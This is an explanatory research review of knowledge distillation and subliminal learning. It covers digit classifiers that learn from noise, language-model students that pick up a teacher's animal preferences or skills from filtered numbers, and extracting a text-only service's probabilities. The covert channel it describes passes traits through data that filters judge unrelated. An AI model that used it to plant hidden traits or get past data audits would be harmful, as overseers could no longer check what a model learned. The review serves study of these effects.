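Using one sampled token gave higher average accuracy on six mathematics tests than using the 16 most probable tokens with rescaling. This suggests that an unbiased estimate from little information can be better than a biased estimate from more.

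A model computes its logits from a last hidden state of $d$ numbers, and $K$ rescaled probabilities give $K-1$ equations for those numbers. Someone who has the teacher's last layer can therefore usually recover the whole distribution from $d+1$ tokens, by the same reasoning as for the linear teacher earlier. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed this on seven teachers. Recovery for Qwen3-8B needs 4,097 of the 151,936 tokens, while published methods use between 10 and 128. Storing the hidden state is simpler and takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with about 304,000 for all the logits.

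### What developers report using

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a single model on its own text with more than ten specialised teachers, using reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The developers stored the teachers' last hidden states and recomputed the logits when needed. They chose the full vocabulary because one-token estimates give noisy gradients and often make training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the report "unusually explicit" about this choice.

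Other developers use soft targets in pretraining. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training small models on a larger model's next-token probabilities. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on a teacher's top $K$ tokens. One part of the loss trains the student to match the total probability the teacher gives those tokens, and another trains it to match their relative probabilities.

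Mistral also used distillation in pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the larger Mistral Medium 3 was a worse teacher than Mistral Small 3.1 at this stage, although a more capable teacher helped in later training. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 describe on-policy distillation or close variants of it.

Training on text alone remains common. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that people routinely fine-tune smaller open models on reasoning sampled from frontier models. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model served as a teacher this way. Thinking Machines Lab cites AIME scores of 55.5% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 69.7% for one with 14 billion, both trained on R1's answers to 800,000 prompts.

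There is little direct evidence on how much the full distribution adds to text from the same teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its method without giving a score for a one-token version. The closest evidence is from experiments by Huang and Wei, in which 16 tokens plus the extra one beat a single sampled token by 0.4 to 3.0 points. But both conditions used the teacher's probabilities, so the difference measures the noise of one-token estimates, not the loss from having only text.

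### What a text-only service reveals

Many commercial services don't return logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. Some also hide the model's reasoning. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), the teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, supplied only visible text. They first wrote brief solutions and then expanded them.

A user of such a service can estimate the probabilities of likely tokens by sending the same prompt many times. Estimating a probability of 0.01 to within roughly 10% of its value takes about 10,000 samples, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. For tokens later in the answer, the user must also be able to supply the beginning of the answer or rely on the same beginning coming up by chance.

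More seriously, the user can't find out what probability the teacher would give to a token the student wrote. Reverse KL requires this probability, so training on samples from the teacher rules it out, as Zucchet and Linderman note. The student can learn what the teacher tends to write, but not how low a probability the teacher would give to each of the student's own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab also cites a 2023 finding that students trained on a teacher's text can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

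A large enough collection of answers can show which teacher wrote them, even if the teachers' habits differ only slightly and no single answer is enough to tell, as long as the differences occur in many contexts. Suppose one teacher uses a token 1% of the time and another uses it 1.2% of the time. In 10,000 draws, that is about 100 uses compared with 120, a difference of two standard deviations that could be chance. In a million draws, it is about 10,000 compared with 12,000, a difference of 20 standard deviations.

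## Learning a task from outputs that never mention it

Small regularities in a teacher's outputs can show which teacher produced them, and can also teach a student a skill that seems unrelated to those outputs. In the missing-3 experiment, the student saw no 3s, but every soft target still included a probability for 3. According to later papers that repeat their work, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student could learn to classify digits without seeing any digits or receiving a probability for any digit. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires something from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to what the student learns.

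### The digit experiment

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment 100 times with different random starting weights. Their network passes a 28-by-28-pixel image through two hidden layers of 256 units and computes 13 logits. Ten of these represent the digits 0 to 9, and the other three, called auxiliary logits, have no assigned meaning.

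The teacher and student start as identical copies of one random network. The teacher trains on MNIST digits for five epochs, with a loss that depends only on the ten digit logits. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise. Its loss depends only on how well its probabilities for the three auxiliary logits match the teacher's. Finally, the student classifies real digits with its ten digit logits, which its training loss did not include.

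On average, the students classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the starting weights.

To see how this is possible, write the last hidden layer's activations for an image $x$ as $h(x)$. Leaving out biases, the two groups of logits are

$$z(x) = W h(x) \quad \text{(digits)}, \qquad a(x) = A\,h(x) \quad \text{(auxiliary)}$$

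The teacher's loss doesn't depend on $A$, so $A$ stays at its random starting values. But training changes $h$, which changes the auxiliary logits. The student has the same $A$, so it can match the new auxiliary logits by changing its own $h$ in a similar way.

The student's digit weights $W$ are useful even though they are still random. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how the teacher learns. At first, the teacher's hidden activations for different digits are jumbled together, so the gradients on $W$ have no consistent direction. Each image's activations, however, have a clear gradient towards the weights for the correct digit. The teacher therefore mostly adapts its hidden layers to its random digit weights, rather than the reverse. If the student acquires similar hidden layers, its own copy of those random weights will work with them.

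### Why the first step goes towards the teacher

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + D$ the teacher's weights after training. For one noise image, let $J$ be the matrix of sensitivities, which gives the change in each auxiliary logit per unit change in each weight. If $D$ is small, the teacher's auxiliary logits differ from the student's by about $JD$. With the squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2}\lVert a_S - a_T\rVert^2$, the student's gradient at the start is

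$$J^\top (a_S - a_T) \approx -J^\top J D$$

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so with a learning rate of $\eta$ the first step is $\eta J^\top J D$. Its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$D^\top(\eta J^\top J D) = \eta\,\lVert JD\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Each noise image contributes such a term, so the inner product for a whole batch can't be negative either. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the auxiliary logits unchanged on every image in the batch.

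Suppose a model has one auxiliary logit and three weights, with $J = (1, -1, 1)$ and $D = (2, 1, 0)$. Then $JD = 1$, and the student's step is proportional to $(1, -1, 1)$. Two of the weights move the wrong way, since the step lowers the second weight, which the teacher raised, and raises the third, which the teacher left alone. But the step's inner product with $D$ is $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$, which is positive, so a small enough step still brings the student closer to the teacher overall. For example, a step of $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ reduces the squared distance to the teacher's weights slightly, from 5 to 4.83.

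Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, which Brockers and colleagues restate and rederive. The result also holds for the softmax loss in the experiment. For that loss, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the first step as $J^\top H J D$, where $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ and $p$ contains the student's auxiliary probabilities. The inner product is then the variance of the three logit changes under those probabilities, so it is never negative.

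The argument fails if teacher and student start from different random weights. Their auxiliary logits then differ mainly because of this mismatch, and the student's first steps mostly reduce that difference instead of copying what the teacher learned.

Even when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the proof covers only the first step, and $J$ changes as a deep network trains. If $J$ stayed fixed, further steps would take the student to the projection of $D$ onto the directions that affect the auxiliary logits, just as the linear students of Phuong and Lampert learn a projection of their teacher's weights.

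The derivation also assumes that the teacher hasn't moved far from its starting point. Madl compared the student's actual first update with the one the approximation predicts. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further from the start.

Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee better digit classification. If the teacher had taken one small gradient step, $D$ would point down the slope of the digit loss, and the student's step could not raise that loss. But after hundreds of steps, $D$ is the sum of many different gradients, so a student that moves a small part of the way along $D$, and also in other directions, could get worse at digits.

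### Weak alignment over many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the student's updates keep helping with digits after the first step. During training, they compared the gradient of the student's auxiliary loss with the gradient of its loss on real digits. They computed the digit gradient only for measurement.

The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees, and was positive on 78% of steps. Almost all of each update therefore had nothing to do with digits, but the small remainder usually helped, and the student took about 300 steps. It learned digits fastest early in training, when the alignment was highest.

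To test whether this remainder caused the learning, they removed it by subtracting the auxiliary gradient's component along the digit gradient whenever the two had a positive inner product. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but the auxiliary loss followed almost the same curve as before. A student can therefore match a teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise equally well whether or not it learns to classify digits.

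However, the intervention left the gradient unchanged whenever the two conflicted. The modified updates could therefore hurt digit classification but, to a first approximation, could not help it, and the loss on digits rose. The result shows that the small positive alignment is necessary here, but the fall to chance may slightly exaggerate its importance.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, offer an explanation for why such a weak effect adds up. They track how a step on a noise image changes the student's digit logits for a real image. Part of the change comes from the teacher's earlier training on the real image, and this part always moves the logits towards what the teacher learned from it. The rest comes from the teacher's training on other images and from changes in $J$. Li and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this remainder is noise that averages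 out. The measurements by Kitkana and Arora fit that assumption.

Madl found that the direction of a student's first update predicts how well the student will do. He trained students on 54 kinds of noise and computed the cosine between each student's first update and the teacher's change $D$. The rank correlation between this cosine and the student's final digit accuracy was 0.95. How much the student reduced its auxiliary loss did not predict its accuracy (the correlation was −0.13). When Madl varied the proportions in a mix of two kinds of noise, the cosine rose from 0.012 to 0.042 and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

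A student trained on noise with only fine detail reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% that Madl had predicted from the cosine. The prediction went against his own intuition that such noise would teach the student little, since digits look smooth. He suggests that recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail too.

Madl also trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that they consistently called each digit by the wrong name. Their students learned the same wrong names. Training on noise must therefore do more than bring out a general ability to tell digits apart, because that ability would not produce one particular set of wrong names.

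Li and colleagues found that noise is a better transfer set than real digits here, and that a single constant image is among the worst. They suggest that random pixels activate the hidden layers in more varied ways, so matching the teacher constrains more of the student's weights. They also found that accuracy rises steeply as the number of auxiliary logits goes from one to about ten, then levels off.

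### When informative outputs teach nothing

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) argue that information about digits in the auxiliary logits is not enough for the student to learn the task, and that the student's weights also have to be close to the teacher's. They used a network with hidden layers twice as wide (512 units each) and varied the teacher's learning rate, which determines how far its weights move from the shared starting point.

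| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The last teacher was about as accurate as the second, but its student learned nothing. The teacher's auxiliary logits still contained an estimated 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 bits for a teacher whose student did well. (Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes 3.32 bits.) Chauhan and Shah conclude that the information was still present, but the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student for the student to use it.

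The information estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the teacher's outputs on real digits, which the student never receives because it trains on noise. The 1.79 bits show that the teacher's auxiliary logits still differ from digit to digit, but not that the student's training data contained as much information as before. The table is better evidence, since it shows that a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether its student will learn.

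Another experiment averaged the auxiliary logits of several teachers, only one of which shared the student's starting weights. Accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, although the estimated information about the digit stayed at about 1.8 bits or more. Averaging also shrinks the differences between logits, but scaling the average back up reduced accuracy with five teachers further, to about 14%. The other teachers' outputs reflect different random weights, so fitting them pulls the student away from the one teacher it could learn from. With ordinary soft targets, averaging several teachers usually helps, because every teacher's logit for "3" means the same thing.

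Chauhan and Shah also found that freezing the student's input layer cut its accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer cut it only to 38.2%. The student therefore learns mainly by changing how it processes the image, not how it turns hidden activations into logits. Li and colleagues found the same in a network with one hidden layer. Training only the hidden layer gave 73.1% accuracy, close to the 75.2% from training the whole network, while training only the auxiliary weights $A$ left accuracy at chance. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training only the biases also leaves the student near chance, so it must do more than add a constant to its activations.

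(Chauhan and Shah's unmodified students scored anywhere from 42% to 64% in different experiments, each with five sets of starting weights. Only comparisons within one experiment mean much.)

In another experiment, they moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages. They measured how similarly the two networks' hidden layers represented test images, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The correlation between this similarity and the student's accuracy was 0.98. But similarity can't fully explain the transfer, because its relation to accuracy differed between experiments. About half the usual transfer remained at a score of about 0.85 when they changed the starting weights, but none remained at 0.89 when they raised the teacher's learning rate.

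### Which weights have to match

Students in these experiments failed when they started from entirely different random weights. Li and colleagues report 9.5% accuracy for such a student, and Madl's students were also at chance. These students had different digit weights $W$, which are enough to cause failure on their own, so the results do not show that the whole network has to share a start.

Brockers and colleagues prove this. Nothing in the student's training changes $W$. If $W$ is random and independent of the teacher's, its ten rows are equally likely to come in any order. Averaged over all the orders, each image gets the correct label one time in ten, however good the hidden layers are. (A single student can still be lucky and get more than 20% right.)

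They then gave the student the teacher's starting values for $W$ and $A$ but new random hidden layers. With enough auxiliary logits, the student still classified digits above chance, though less well than with a fully shared start. This worked even when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer, or a convolutional architecture. The first-order argument doesn't apply to these students, because their hidden layers start far from the teacher's. The shared $A$ acts as a fixed set of measurements of the teacher's hidden activations. A student that reproduces those measurements on noise has to match part of the teacher's activations, and if the match extends to real digits, the shared $W$ can classify them. With 256 hidden units, ten auxiliary logits capture only about 4% of the activations' variance, so these students need more auxiliary logits.

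The auxiliary weights matter less if the student's hidden layers start with the same weights as the teacher's. When Chauhan and Shah replaced only the student's auxiliary weights with new random ones, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 38.0%. When they also replaced the digit weights, it fell to 9.3%. So the student needs the teacher's digit weights, or something close to them, and either its hidden layers or its auxiliary weights must also match the teacher's at the start.

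A fully shared initialization is not always enough, either. Brockers and colleagues found that students did much worse when the networks were very wide, even though their teachers were still accurate. This happened mainly because gradient noise gradually rotated the student's auxiliary weights away from the teacher's. Freezing those weights made the decline much slower.

These results complicate the idea of dark knowledge. When a teacher gives a BMW a higher probability of being a garbage truck than a carrot, a person can see what that means, and a student with any starting weights can learn from it. An auxiliary logit has no meaning by itself, and a student can learn about digits from it only because the student already has some of the teacher's random weights that connect the auxiliary logits to the digit logits.

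Hinton and colleagues' view of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs works for the ten digit logits, since a student that copied them on every image would classify digits exactly as the teacher does. It doesn't work for the three auxiliary logits, because the digit weights have no effect on them. A student could match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on every possible image and still not learn from them which digit logit stands for a 3, so it must already have that information. At least in these small networks, some of the dark knowledge in a teacher's outputs is therefore available only to a student whose weights partly match the teacher's, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models can pass on preferences without a shared initialization.

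## Traits passed through numbers written by a language model

The students in the digit experiments trained on their teachers' probabilities. A student language model can pick up a trait from sampled text alone, even when the text contains only numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, and several later papers describe and repeat their experiment.

In the version in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a language model with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) stating that the model loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask this teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as the same model without the cat prompt and trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The researchers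 then ask it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned a cat rose from 9.5% to 39.0%.

Some numbers are associated with animals. A model that loves cats might write 9 more often because people say cats have nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a second language model screened out sequences with any such association, including character codes that spell "cat". The students still came to prefer cats.

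Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but found it with Qwen for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

### How samples carry a signal

The student in this experiment receives the teacher's sampled answers, not its probability distributions. But the average of many samples approaches the soft target, so a large collection of numbers still reflects how the system prompt shifted the teacher's probabilities.

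Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this shift with a "preference gap". For an answer $r$ and a prompt about owls, it is

$$G(r) = \ln P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \ln P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

where both probabilities come from the same model. A single answer can have a negative gap. But if the owl-prompted teacher writes the answers, the average gap is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution at all.

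If the owl prompt raises the probability of the number 087 from 1% to 1.2%, the average gap in log-probability is about 0.0002 per number. Over 300,000 numbers, the gap adds up to nearly 60, which makes the dataset as a whole far more probable under the owl prompt than without it.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far training moves a student in the direction of the teacher's prompt. For a single training step on a single answer, the correlation between the answer's gap and the movement was 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps, and the correlation across groups was 0.77 to 0.85. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because averaging removes noise and so usually raises correlations between groups. Still, the results fit the pattern in the digit experiments, where a very weak effect on each step added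 up over many steps.

None of this explains why the student comes to prefer owls. The student could fit the data by learning that 087 is slightly more common than before, without changing its favourite animal. Something in the model must link the numbers to the animal, and researchers disagree about what it is.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that the link is in the model's last layer. If $w_{087}$ and $w_{\text{owl}}$ are the weights for the two tokens, and training adds a small multiple $\epsilon\, w_{087}$ to the last hidden state, the logit for "owl" changes by

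$$\epsilon\, w_{\text{owl}} \cdot w_{087}$$

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so the weight vectors for different tokens can't all be at right angles to one another. The probabilities of some unrelated tokens will therefore rise and fall together, and Zur and colleagues call these tokens entangled. In their account, a teacher that favors owls writes 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to write 087 more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

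They found such numbers by asking an owl-loving model for its favourite animal and checking which number tokens had the highest probability. A prompt can then produce the preference without any training. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers had worked for seven. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in data from that animal's teacher than in data from other teachers.

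The theory also predicts that unlikely numbers matter, since entangled tokens usually have low probabilities. When Zur and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability of at least 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens therefore seem to contribute to the transfer, but much of it occurs without them.

Other evidence is less favourable. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persists when the training data contain no entangled tokens. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal in the work by Cloud and colleagues. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the student can't be learning from the frequencies alone.

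In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested the theory on many traits. They gave teachers 30 favourite colours, cities, animals or trees, and measured how much each student's probability rose for all 30 answers, not just the teacher's. Two measures of entanglement barely predicted the results. The correlation was below 0.2 in most of the 12 settings and never exceeded 0.44. So although a number in the prompt can change a model's favourite animal, this is probably not the main way that training on numbers changes it.

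### Positions where teachers would disagree

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. Later papers describe these as the few positions in the data where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Hadley and Gultepe report that these tokens provide most of the signal, and Nief and colleagues report that leaving them out of the student's loss eliminates the effect.

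In the simplest case, each teacher always writes its most likely next token. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher continue the same number sequence. If both would write 4 next, the 4 gives a student no information about which teacher wrote it. If the owl-loving teacher would write 6 instead, the token distinguishes the two teachers.

Identifying divergence tokens shows where the signal is in the data, but it doesn't explain why training on a 4 instead of a 6 would make a student express a preference for cats. The finding is therefore consistent with several explanations of what changes inside the student.

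### A single steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that the cat prompt acts mostly like such a vector and that the student learns to add a similar one. If $h(s, x)$ is the model's activation for system prompt $s$ and number request $x$, the teacher's vector is the average change that the prompt causes:

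$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The student's vector $v_{\text{student}}$ is the average change that training causes, measured with a neutral prompt before and after training. It became closely aligned with the trait's teacher vector during training. In a student trained on neutral numbers, the cosine between this change and a trait's teacher vector stayed at about 0.1.

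This account explains how numbers could transmit a preference. Adding the cat vector makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its number probabilities in ways unrelated to cats. The filter removes any talk of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student can fit those numbers by learning the vector, which then also affects its answers about animals.

The researchers tested this by adding and removing the vectors. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even with the cat prompt still in place. A teacher with the vector but no cat prompt passed on the preference. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's preference for cats, but not all of it. These results are strong because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause, though they don't claim that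 one vector explains everything.

The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the correlation between how well a vector steered the untrained model and how well the trait passed to a student was 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't steer Qwen, and students didn't acquire those preferences. The peacock vector did steer it, and the student hadn't acquired the preference after two epochs but had after ten.

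Zhao and Zhong found support for this in their larger set of traits. They took the change in activations that each teacher's prompt caused, added 30% of it to an untrained model's activations, and recorded which answers became more probable. The results predicted the students' changes with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81, far better than the entanglement measures did.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree. They compared students of teachers given a system prompt with students of teachers given a steering vector. Students of steered teachers learned to add a vector very similar to the teacher's, at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although their preference for the animal was as strong or stronger. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student's weights and trained only a vector on the numbers, which worked well with numbers from steered teachers but not reliably with numbers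 from prompted ones.

The first of these comparisons doesn't quite test the same claim. Hadley and Gultepe took their cat vector from the request "Tell me about cat", while the vector in the other paper is the shift that the cat prompt causes while the model writes numbers. A student could match one and not the other. The second comparison doesn't have this problem, but it allowed a vector at only one layer of Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, and a system prompt changes the activations at every layer. Prompted students most likely learn something that a vector approximates well in some models and poorly in others.

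Findings also conflict on whether the choice of optimizer matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the trait transfers with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominate the updates. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer with both kinds of optimizer.

### Accidental structure in the weights

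The link could reflect something meaningful that the model learned about cats and numbers, or it could be an accident of its weights. Hadley and Gultepe tried to test this by adding random noise to the weights and using the same noisy model as teacher and student. They reasoned that the noise should weaken the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait, since noise would obscure them, but strengthen it if accidental connections did, since noise would add more of them.

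Adding noise to the weights made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, over ten random seeds. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the weights' own in Gemma and 15% in Llama, and it hardly changed the models' favourite animals before training. The result supports accidental connections as the explanation, but noise could strengthen transfer in another way, for example by making a model's choice of numbers more sensitive to any prompt. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge they haven't shown that noise causes transfer in ordinary models.

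They also argue that such connections should not preserve meaning, so a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions need not produce similar data. The results of Zhao and Zhong contradict this. In all 30 of their conditions, covering five models and several kinds of output, students gained more on answers related to the teacher's trait than on unrelated ones. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. (With 30 answers to choose from, chance would give 96.7%, so the teacher's own trait still did much better than a random one.)

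The two findings are compatible, because similar colours can have similar links to numbers even when those links are accidental. If emerald and green have similar internal representations, prompts about them will shift the number probabilities in similar ways, even if no person could see why those numbers go with green.

### Why the rank of the adapter matters

The students of open models in these studies trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

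$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at ranks from 1 to 512. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the teacher's animal, averaged over datasets from six random seeds.

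| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

Transfer rises and then falls with rank, in an inverted U, but the peak is in a different place for each animal. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, which is the best rank for cats and a poor one for eagles, so some of their failures were probably due to the choice of rank. Dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Under full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared for every animal. (The paper's text puts the peaks for wolf and eagle at rank 64, but its detailed results put them at 32 and 128.)

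Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by learning the digit frequencies directly or by learning the preference that produced them. A student with very few adjustable weights may be unable to do either, and one with many may learn the digit frequencies easily. The researchers do not explain why the best rank differs between animals.

They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. This is too broad, because the digit students trained all their weights. It is also uncertain for the OpenAI models that showed the most reliable transfer, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The evidence is stronger for preferences in open language models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

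### Dependence on the system prompt

A student can acquire the preference and show it only in a familiar context. By default, Qwen's system prompt says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students with this prompt, with a version that says ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or with an empty one, and tested each student with all three. These are the results for wolves at rank 32:

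| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

With each test prompt, the student that had trained with that prompt scored highest. With an empty prompt, the Qwen-trained student scored 12.9%, above the untrained model's 8.9%. The difference probably isn't leftover transfer, because the ChatGPT-trained student scored almost the same with an empty prompt. This suggests that Qwen mentions wolves about that often whenever the prompt is empty.

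Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee that a preference will transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, owl and cat preferences didn't transfer at any rank. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" raised the wolf score at rank 8 from 20.8% to 65.6% but lowered the cat score from 39.0% to 0.7%. Nief and colleagues say that prompts without a named entity tend to have weak effects, but a paragraph of gibberish about ceiling fans and carburettors produced a higher eagle score at rank 8 than the Qwen prompt did (39.6% compared with 22.8%).

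They switched the LoRA weights on and off at individual tokens while the student answered, to find where in the text the preference arises. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little. The relevant weights were mainly in the first half of the model's layers, and at ranks below 64 the strongest single direction in $BA$ alone produced most of the preference.

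The student therefore seems to learn to add a signal for wolves whenever it processes a token that was present throughout its training. This fits the description of a steering vector fairly well, except that particular tokens trigger it. When the system prompt was empty, the markers between conversation turns triggered the signal instead, and without those markers the effect disappeared.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found a similar dependence on context. Students trained on worked solutions to problems showed little preference when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, and more when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

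### The teacher's temperature

Nief and colleagues also varied the temperature at which the teacher wrote its numbers. The strongest transfer for cats came from a teacher that always wrote its top answer, while higher temperatures worked better for eagles.

The result for cats means that a student can acquire a preference without any information about the teacher's less probable answers. Keeping only the top answers can even exaggerate a small shift in the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a neutral model gives 6 a probability of 0.50 and 4 a probability of 0.48, and the cat prompt swaps the two. The share of 4s rises from 48% to 50% in sampled data, but from 0% to 100% in top-answer data.

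If another prompt leaves the probability of 4 at 0.50 and raises that of 6 from 0.20 to 0.30, the top answer is still 4, so only sampling can reveal the change. Nief and colleagues suspect that differences of this kind explain the results, with cat teachers more confident than eagle teachers at the important digits, but they didn't measure this confidence directly.

Transfer also depends heavily on chance. The random seed used to generate the numbers affected it much more than the seed used for training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen students of whale-loving teachers mentioned whales 48.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29.7 percentage points between runs. A single run with one animal is therefore weak evidence for or against any of these theories.

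### Skills that students acquire

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students can acquire skills as well as preferences, using a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. Preferences are simple enough to put in a prompt, but for this test the teacher was trained on the skill instead.

One skill was predicting the output of a small neural network that has 420 random weights and turns four whole numbers into four others. No model could have been trained on this function before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. The researchers removed every continuation or answer that contained digits or the task's words, and trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most probable tokens at each position.

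They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student, 32 most probable tokens | 0.38 |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 |

The student trained on the teacher's probabilities beat the best linear formula, so it had learned part of the network's nonlinear behaviour from text on other subjects. The student trained on sampled tokens learned nothing about the function, but it did learn to answer with four whole numbers every time, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

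The other skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which the original model could already do with 27.3% accuracy. Here the student trained on sampled text, 11,000 answers to unrelated requests, and reached 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. Sampled tokens may therefore be enough to strengthen a skill that a student partly has, even if they are a poor way to pass on an entirely new one. This conclusion is tentative because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

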